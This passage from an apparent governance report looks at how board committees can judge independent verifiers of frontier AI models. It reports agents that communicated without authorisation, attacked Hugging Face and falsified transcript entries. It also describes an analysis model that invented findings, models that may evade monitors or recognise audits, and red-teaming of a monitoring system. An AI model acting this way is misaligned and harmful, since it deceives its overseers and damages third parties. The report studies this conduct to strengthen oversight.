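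A committee could therefore trust the conclusion without trusting the argument for it. Suppose the committee's prior was 10% that the model could automate research, and the survey results were almost as likely if it could as if it couldn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.8). The survey alone would lower the probability to 8.2%. If METR's other evidence had a likelihood ratio of 0.1, that evidence alone would lower the probability from 10% to 1.1%.

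The difference matters when Anthropic builds its next model. If it used a similar survey to argue that a stronger model was safe, a committee that remembered only that METR had agreed might accept an argument that METR had rejected.

METR also changed how it reports on documents that a company revises during the review. In 2025 it published a review of only the final version of Anthropic's report. It disclosed only in a footnote that an earlier draft of the review had listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant, while the published review listed 12, 3 of them significant. In March and May 2026, METR reviewed both the original and revised versions, and advised readers to consult the review of the original. That review shows how reliable the developer's reports are before an outsider corrects them, which a committee needs to know whenever it receives a report that no outsider has reviewed.

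### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

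OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the company's own investigation, its plans to prevent another attack, or a later break-in to its infrastructure. Their report therefore gives a committee evidence about what the agents did during those 18 days but almost none about whether OpenAI responded well.

The investigators' evidence improved over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main unauthorised message board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. To test how complete these were, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced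 each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the messages, although some transcripts had parts missing.

This was a good check, because OpenAI could not have known which messages the investigators would draw. But OpenAI had also supplied the record of messages, so the check could not reveal communication missing from both sources. The investigators found evidence of some communication elsewhere and thought it was a small share of the total.

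The agents had falsified entries in over 90 of the transcripts, or more than 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. They argued that if agents had learned to hide large falsifications completely, some half-successful attempts would probably have been visible too. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and left their failures in the record.

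The three investigators could not read all this material, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators found that it had left a large amount of data out of one figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, which could have made their conduct look better than it was. The investigators had no specific evidence that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

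They checked what they could by hand, but spot checks can easily miss occasional errors. They point out that nobody could have done a similar investigation without AI in the time available, and they say they are less sure of these findings than they would be about a simpler incident.

METR took no fee for the work but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admitted a conflict of interest that is harder to measure. They knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

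A critic could object that OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could decide whether METR would ever return, and that the investigators concede they had this in mind as they wrote. The investigators can answer that they disclosed all these limits and that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

The verifier's conflict of interest is a reason to doubt the reassuring claims, such as that the falsified entries were minor, but not the finding that hundreds of agents took part. The same is true for any verifier who wants to please a developer.

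Some findings require even less trust. In October 2026, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can check a reported weakness by repeating the attack, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the two attackers found every weakness.

### Wider access and heavier redaction

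In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the review challenged Anthropic's methods but still affirmed that the risk was low.

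For the other section, METR had much more information. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using test scores of unreleased models, training data, company forecasts and staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

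METR's members did not all read the evidence the same way, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review after reading her colleagues' report. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that AI had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A committee that knows of such disagreements can better judge how firmly the evidence supports the finding.

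The review with more access produced the more uncomfortable finding, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so the comparison does not prove that access was the reason.

Readers outside Anthropic can check very little of the November work because the company removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to a METR statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

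Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. This is a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, but it applies much less to a board committee that already has access to the company's secrets.

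The terms of publication have varied widely:

| METR's work | What the company could remove | What METR reported about removals |
|---|---|---|
| **Review for Anthropic, October 2025** | Confidential information, by informal understanding | Anthropic made no changes |
| **Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026** | Non-public evidence | Nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted |
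| **Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026** | Any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work | Nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted |
| **Light review for Anthropic, October 2026** | Anything, including the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
| **High-access work at Anthropic, November 2026** | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence |

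A company's right to remove text is therefore a poor guide to how much it will remove. Anthropic had its strongest formal power over the October review and did not use it, perhaps because the reviewers had seen only one document. It removed far more when METR had seen more. Readers can check the statement about redactions in each report to see whether the missing text affects the conclusion.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and could read the models' reasoning. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could therefore publish a conclusion that a company disliked, but possibly without the evidence needed to persuade a sceptical reader.

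### What employee-like access depends on

The six METR employees who began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 have better terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

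Most verifiers at Anthropic have less freedom than METR, the only one in the highest of the company's three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. A committee reading a report labeled "independent evaluation" should ask which of these arrangements the verifier had.

Excluding design details could affect findings about hidden misbehaviour. On its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it writes, which someone reading its reasoning could not see. Whether it does depends on the model's design, so if Anthropic interprets the exclusion broadly, METR may have to take Anthropic's word for it.

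Six people also cannot read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from people who work in computer security. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and that six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up.

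Suppose three documents mention a serious problem and the team reads 5% of all documents, chosen at random. It then has only a 14% chance of reading at least one of the three. A team embedded in a company would instead ask employees where the problems are, so employees' willingness to talk is one of the most important parts of the access.

A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about that willingness. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details,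 that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, it also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason.

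Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would stop working with outside organisations, and Korbak worried about METR in particular. But in November, OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors.

But even if the dismissals were fully justified, employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with a verifier are safe, and some would say less. Hearing few complaints at such a company is therefore weaker evidence that it has few problems. The company could reduce the uncertainty by telling employees in writing what they may share with embedded assessors and letting them talk to assessors privately.

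### Who pays and who can end the access

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* states that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The $400,000 of free use that OpenAI gave it is less than 1% of that sum, so METR could probably manage without such gifts. But only the companies can provide access to their unreleased models and internal records, so METR depends on them much more for access than for money.

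Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic has said publicly that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 would allow a direct fee that does not depend on the findings, but its signatories also want verifiers to have no other significant commercial business with the AI company. Anthropic describes Accenture as a firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI across many industries. Such a consultancy has an interest in good relations with the companies that supply its clients' models, even if its evaluators receive a fixed fee.

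A committee should therefore find out how much other work Accenture does with Anthropic, and whether the people who evaluate the models answer to the people who sell that work.

METR's critics are more concerned about personal ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

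METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That is a stronger answer to accusations of bribery than to concerns about friendship, because people can be lenient with friends without being paid.

METR's record offers some evidence about whether it goes easy on Anthropic. All five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports agreed that the risk was low. Suppose that, when the risk is low, a biased verifier agrees 95% of the time and an unbiased one 80%. Five agreements would then be only about 2.4 times as likely from a biased verifier as from an unbiased one, since (0.95/0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4. The reviews also contain findings that a biased verifier would have been less likely to publish, such as the miscounted survey answer and the threshold that Anthropic's models may have crossed. METR published the threshold finding in the month Anthropic planned to go public. If a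 biased verifier were only a third as likely as an unbiased one to publish it, that finding alone would outweigh the five agreements.

These numbers are invented, and METR's friendships could still affect how it words a criticism or which questions it thinks to ask. But a committee has more reason to believe a verifier with a record of unwelcome findings than one whose only evidence of independence is a contract.

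Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes, but it granted the access voluntarily. If the terms guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the verifier found, the verifier would be under less pressure to soften an unwelcome report, at least until the period was about to end.

### How to find out what verifiers miss

Companies and verifiers could measure how much access matters. A team could estimate the probability that a model has a serious fault after reading the developer's public report, again after testing the model from outside, and again after working inside the company. If the last step regularly changed the estimate, committees would have a reason to discount reports by verifiers who lacked inside access. If it rarely did, skipping that step would save time and money.

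Two teams working separately inside the same company could also estimate how many problems both had missed. Suppose the first team finds 15 problems and the second finds 12, including 9 that the first team also found. The second team has found 60% of the first team's problems. If its 12 problems are also 60% of the total, there are about 20 problems. Together the teams have found 18, so about two remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Teams that rely on the same helpful employees, or are denied access to the same documents, will tend to find the same problems, so they will have missed more than the estimate suggests.

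Independence is harder to test, because a report gives little sign of whether the verifier wanted to be invited back. A neutral body could assign some verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, while companies choose and pay others for similar work. If the assigned verifiers reported substantially more faults, and other teams could reproduce those faults, committees should trust clean reports from company-chosen verifiers less. Another test will come when METR's six employees at Anthropic publish something the company would have preferred to keep quiet, as they eventually will. Committees can then check whether those employees keep their access.

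## How a committee should combine the finding with its own judgement

Committee members usually have some opinion of a model before a verifier reports on it. They may have used it or heard staff talk about it. The track-record argument implies that they will often make an expert's answer worse by adjusting it, while under the evidential view they can reasonably adjust it when they know something the expert did not. Psychologists have found that most people give advice too little weight.

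### How much weight people give to advice

In the standard experiment, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The *weight of advice* is how far the person moves towards the adviser:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a board member guesses that a model can complete 10-hour tasks, a verifier says 20 hours, and the member settles on 14. The member has moved 4 hours across a 10-hour gap, so the weight of advice is 40%.

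*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. In its first study, 25 students estimated the dates of historical events and gave advice a weight of 29%, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). The meta-analysis combined 129 sets of data on 17,296 people and found an average weight of 39%. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, the best weight is 50%, because averaging cancels part of each person's error.

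People do respond to signs of quality. They gave a weight of 32% to advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. But even 50% is too little when the adviser is more accurate than the person receiving the advice, as *Context of advice* points out. If the typical errors of the committee and the expert are σ_c and σ_e, and the errors are independent, then:

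best weight for the expert = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_e²)

Suppose the committee's typical error is three times the expert's. The best weight is then 90%:

| Weight given to the expert | Typical error of the result (expert alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 3.00 |
| **39%** | 1.87 |
| **48%** | 1.63 |
| **90%** | 0.95 |
| **100%** | 1.00 |

A committee that copied this expert's estimate would do almost as well as one that found the ideal weighting of the expert's estimate and its own. If the committee adjusted the expert's estimate as people usually do, its error would be at least 63% larger than the expert's. If the committee's errors had a correlation of one third or more with the expert's, its own estimate would not help at all. This is a good reason to defer on numerical estimates where the expert is clearly more accurate.

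Some discounting may be justified, though. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in laboratory experiments show a caution that serves them well elsewhere, where trusting the wrong person can do them serious harm. *Decision-making for a social world* similarly suggests that we favour our own beliefs because other people may mislead us, and that hearing their arguments helps us do better. A committee has reason to be similarly cautious when a verifier depends on the developer, but only about claims the verifier has an interest in making.

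In *Receiving other people's advice*, people who knew more about a subject discounted advice more, and everyone gave less weight to advice far from their first opinion. A board member with a background in machine learning may therefore be the hardest to persuade, even if they have never looked for hidden misbehaviour. The committee is also likely to resist surprising findings, which are the most likely to change its decision.

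Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a committee thinks a verifier's false alarm rate on sound models is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. One false alarm raises the probability of the 20% rate from 50% to 80%, and about eight correct reports on sound models would be needed to bring it back to 50%. But even a verifier with the 5% rate has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm over ten sound models. A committee that stopped listening after one false alarm would dismiss many good verifiers, and verifiers who expected this would keep their suspicions to themselves.

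### Why groups listen less than individuals

Working together can make people less willing to use outside advice. In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) asked individuals and pairs to estimate percentages, such as the share of households with pets. Pairs gave outside advice a weight of about 20%, compared with 32% for individuals. The pairs were more confident in their own answers, but they would have been more accurate if they had given advice as much weight as individuals did.

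Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt replied in 2013 that pairs should give advice less weight than individuals should. A pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so an adviser's opinion is one of three and should get about 33% of the weight, compared with 50% when it is advising an individual. Pairs had given advice about two thirds as much weight as individuals had, which is the ratio this reasoning recommends.

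Minson and Mueller (2013) answered that the pairs did not really have two opinions, because the partners had talked before either committed to an estimate. The pairs' average error was 40.4 percentage points, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked separately gave an error of 34.4 points. To reach the right answer, a pair would have had to give an individual adviser a weight of 52.9%.

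Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, tested the disagreement in three further studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. One study used some questions on which people err in both directions, so a partner's opinion should help, and others on which nearly everyone errs in the same direction, so it should help very little. Pairs gave advice a weight of 23% on the first kind of question and 27% on the second, while individuals gave it 40% and 39%. Pairs therefore listened less than individuals even when they had no good reason to.

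Committee members who have all heard the same briefing from the developer may all make the same mistake. Five members who agree for the same reason provide little more evidence than one, but they will probably feel much surer than one member would.

Members can protect some of their independence by writing down their views before they talk. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick) found that discussion made estimates less accurate when people had not first made their own, because they considered a narrower range of answers. When people had made their own estimates first, discussion could help them eliminate very large errors.

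### What members leave unsaid

Discussion should also let a group combine what its members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this by asking students to choose a student president in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, although the group together had the full list.

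In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided among them.

Stasser and Titus attribute such failures to two biases in what group members mention. Members tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of five members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has a 92% chance of hearing a fact that all five know but only a 40% chance of hearing one that a single member knows.

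Coffeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who had to choose a manager in 47 groups of three. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others had four strengths and six weaknesses, but each member's partial information made the best candidate look worse than the rest. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, but members were satisfied with how they had decided.

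About half the groups used a discussion procedure, either assigning each member a candidate to argue for or listing the pros and cons. Members of these groups felt they had weighed the arguments better, but they did not choose better candidates. Only 23 groups used a procedure, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a board should not assume that a structured discussion will reveal what its members know.

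Everyone on an AI committee may have read the verifier's summary, but perhaps only one member noticed in an appendix that the verifier could not see the model's reasoning. Before the meeting, the chair could ask all members to send in any relevant fact missing from the summary, and then circulate the list. No experiment described here has tested this, but at least it does not depend on someone remembering to speak up.

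### Judgement against a formula

Once members have the facts, they have to combine them. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of this task in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The studies compared predictions by clinicians and other professionals in medicine, psychology and education with those of a fixed statistical rule. On average, the rule was about 10% more accurate. It did clearly better in 63 studies, the professionals did clearly better in 8, and the results were similar in the other 65.

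These studies examine experts' predictions in their own fields. The board members in the Dutch experiment were experienced decision-makers but had no outside expert to consult. The research on advice mostly tested students and online volunteers, who often received advice from people like themselves. This research shows how readily people discount other people's opinions, but not how a committee would treat a specialist who knows far more than its members do.

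Grove's result favours calculating probabilities over relying on a general impression, for verifiers as well as committees. But the rules in these studies usually came from records of past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has many such records for hidden faults in AI models. A committee that uses a formula with guessed inputs will treat similar reports alike, but it can't expect the accuracy of a rule based on data.

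A formula can also omit a decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a man who has just broken his leg and a rule that predicts whether he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the rule. But people see such exceptions too often, so a committee could agree in advance which facts would justify overriding the formula, such as proof that the verifier examined the wrong version of the model.

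### What the law and auditors require

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, protects company directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report. Under section 141(e) of its corporation law, the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and someone must have selected the expert with reasonable care on the company's behalf. A board that relied on a specialist in biological weapons for a finding about deception might not meet the requirement about the expert's competence.

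The protection doesn't cover directors who ask no questions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after the chief executive spoke for 20 minutes. They had not read the agreement or asked how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court said that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance" and ruled against the directors.

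Directors can also be legally protected even when they are badly informed. Disney's board relied on a pay consultant when it approved a contract with a new president, Michael Ovitz, who left after about 14 months with a package worth roughly $140 million. The consultant later wished he had made a spreadsheet showing what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the court held that the shareholders' complaint did not overcome the directors' right to rely on the consultant.

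US auditors follow the standard AS 1210 when they hire a specialist, such as an actuary to help check a company's pension liabilities. The auditor must assess the specialist's skill and objectivity, agree on what the specialist will do, and evaluate the data, assumptions and methods behind the conclusion. How much the auditor has to review depends on the specialist's skill and objectivity, the risk of a serious error, and how much the audit relies on the work. If the specialist's report has limitations that affect its use, or conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must do more work or ask the specialist to do it.

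The auditing rule is a better model for a committee than the Delaware rule because it ties the amount of checking to the risk, without requiring the auditor to repeat the specialist's calculations. But neither rule requires anyone to know how often the expert misses a problem, which a committee needs to know before relying on a clean report.

### Recording a prior and a threshold

In the hypothetical case from the start of this report, a verifier spent three weeks on a finished model and reported no serious hidden misbehaviour to the committee. Before anyone opens the verifier's report, each member privately writes down their estimate of the probability that the model has a fault, and the highest probability at which they would still release it. Suppose the group settles on a prior of 10% and will release the model only if the probability is below 5%.

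The threshold depends on what is at stake. If releasing a sound model brings a benefit *G*, and releasing a faulty one does harm *L*, release is worthwhile on average only when:

probability of a fault < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A threshold of 5% therefore means that the members consider the harm 19 times as large as the benefit.

One objection to recording a prior is that people who already hold an opinion improve their estimates by consulting others, but by less than they could (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012). They give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them. A committee can reduce this problem by basing the prior on models of the same general kind, before members form a view of the model under review, and then updating it with Bayes' rule. Members who updated by instinct would probably stay too close to their first number.

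The prior affects how good the verifier has to be. If *π* is the prior, *t* the threshold and *f* the false-alarm rate, a clean report brings the risk below the threshold only if:

detection rate > 1 − (1 − *f*) × [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *π*) / *π*]

With a threshold of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this gives:

| Prior probability of a fault | Detection rate the verifier must exceed |
|---|---|
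| **5%** | 5% |
| **10%** | 55% |
| **15%** | 72% |
| **20%** | 80% |
| **30%** | 88% |

If one member's prior is 5% and another's is 20%, they could agree completely about the verifier and still disagree about the release. They should compare their reasons for those priors before they read the report, while neither knows which prior will favour the result they want.

Members then read the report, separate the verifier's observations from the finding, and set aside any recommendation. They also check that the tests match the decision. If the verifier tested the model as a chatbot but the developer plans to let it run software unattended, even an excellent detection rate for chatbots would not justify the release.

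### When nobody knows the detection rate

Suppose the tests do match, but the members have so little evidence of how often this verifier catches hidden faults that they think the detection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. After a clean report, the remaining risk is 7.6% if the rate is 30% and 1.2% if it is 90%, so it could be above or below the 5% threshold. The committee should release the model if the detection rate is above 55%, and hold it back otherwise.

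If the committee has to decide at once, it should use the average of the detection rates it considers possible. If it thought rates of 30% and 90% equally likely, the average would be 60%, the risk 4.5%, and release would be justified. But it can also wait and find out the true rate. If the benefit of releasing a sound model is 1 and the harm of releasing a faulty one is 19, releasing now has an expected value of about 0.11. If the committee first learned the true rate, and released only if it was 90%, the expected value would be about 0.37. So it should wait if the loss from finding out is less than 0.26, or about a quarter of the benefit of releasing a sound model.

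The committee should therefore ask for the verifier's results in blind tests. Showing that the detection rate exceeds 55% takes far fewer tests than showing that it is close to 100%. Six faulty models are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 55% if the verifier finds the fault in all of them, and nine are enough if the verifier misses one. A developer could arrange these tests in weeks if they were short.

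The requirement would be much harder to meet if models can recognise an audit. If 40% of models with a real fault behave well during the audit, a verifier who catches 90% of planted faults catches only 54% of real ones, just below what the committee needs. The verifier would have to catch about 92% of planted faults, and show it with 35 successes in a row. The committee would then learn more by asking how the verifier checked for evaluation awareness than by asking for a longer list of past successes.

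If no test results exist, the committee can ask for a second verifier that uses different methods. Suppose each verifier catches 40% of faults and has a 5% false-alarm rate. One clean report leaves a 6.6% risk of a fault. A second clean report lowers the risk to 4.2% if the verifiers miss faults independently, but only to 5.6% if the second verifier misses 80% of the faults that the first one missed. A second team that repeats the first team's tests may therefore not be enough to justify a release, even if both teams are equally skilled.

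Until the committee receives one of these answers, it has neither accepted nor rejected the finding. It should record why it is waiting, what evidence would lead to a release, and which of its assumptions came from data. Later members can then check whether the committee was too trusting or too cautious.

If the committee releases the model, it should also set an expiry date for its decision. Suppose blind tests show a detection rate of 75%, so the risk after a clean report is 2.8%. Suppose also that changes to the model or its software have a 1% chance each month of introducing a new serious fault. The risk would then be 4.7% after two months and 5.7% after three, so the finding should expire after two. Some events should end it sooner. Charnock and colleagues suggest reviewing an assessment after a major increase in a model's abilities, wider access to tools, changes to monitoring or permissions,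 a serious incident or the failure of a safety control. The developer would have to tell the committee about such changes, since many are visible only inside the company.

### Acting sooner when a decision can be reversed

The committee may be able to approve a limited trial instead of a full release. Suppose the developer could offer the model to a few customers for a month, monitor it closely, and withdraw it immediately if something went wrong. The benefit if the model is sound might fall from 1 to 0.1, and the harm if it is faulty from 19 to 0.9. The threshold would then rise from 5% to 10%. Even if the verifier's detection rate were only 30%, the 7.6% risk after a clean report would be low enough for the trial.

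The trial would also give the committee more evidence, but it may be harder to reverse than it appears. The developer can withdraw the model only if someone notices the fault, and a model that hides its misbehaviour from a verifier may also hide it from customers. Some harm can't be undone. A developer can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no release to reverse. Before applying a higher threshold, the committee should ask what could go wrong before someone stops the trial, and who has the authority to stop it.

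### When verifiers disagree

A committee can easily mishandle a disagreement between verifiers by counting votes. Suppose the prior risk is 10%, each verifier has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one verifier raises an alarm. If the verifiers' reports are independent, two clean reports from others would still leave the risk at about 10%, even though two of the three verifiers found nothing. A third clean report would be needed to bring the risk below 5%.

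The committee should find out what the verifiers disagree about. If they observed different things, one can rerun the other's tests with the same model version and settings. If they agree on what happened but interpret it differently, they can each predict the result of a new test. Suppose one verifier thinks the model evades its monitor in 20% of a certain kind of run, and another thinks the rate is 1%. If 50 new, independent runs contain no evasion, that result had a probability of about 0.001% if the first verifier is right and 61% if the second is. This would nearly settle the dispute, unless the model recognised that it was being tested, so the verifiers should agree beforehand on how they would detect that.

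Verifiers may also agree on the probability of a fault and disagree only about whether that risk is acceptable. The committee should decide this, since another test won't settle it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a report could include any unresolved disagreement between verifier and developer. It should also include disagreements between verifiers, so that the committee doesn't receive a compromise that neither side believes.

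### Where serious findings should go

The committee needs less certainty about the verifier to act on an alarm than to act on a clean report. With the same 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, the risk after an alarm is 40% if the detection rate is 30%, and 67% if it is 90%. Both are far above the threshold, so the committee can hold the release immediately and investigate afterwards.

A committee can respond to an alarm only if it hears about it. Charnock and colleagues propose that findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, and exceptional ones to a government body if the company's own procedures fail. However, the employee may have reasons to play down a costly finding, or too little authority to act on it. The board helps only if it is independent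 and can compel the company to act. A government body may have stronger powers, but companies may be less willing to give access to verifiers who can report to it.

Informal arrangements can work well when the company agrees there is a problem. METR did not publicly describe an escalation procedure for its 2026 pilot at Anthropic, and Anthropic fixed one monitoring fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it. A formal procedure matters more when the company disputes the finding or the repair would delay a release.

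Charnock and colleagues leave open how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. One possible rule is to escalate any concern that would raise the risk above the committee's threshold. If a clean report had left a 2.8% risk, evidence that is twice as likely to appear with a faulty model as with a sound one would raise it to about 5.5%. A verifier's unexplained suspicion could meet that standard, so the committee would hear about it before anyone had proved it.

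The committee should also set a deadline for the company to respond and have the verifier test any repair. A verifier whose assessment has ended may not learn until the next review that the company ignored a warning. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities when every agreed route fails, without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.
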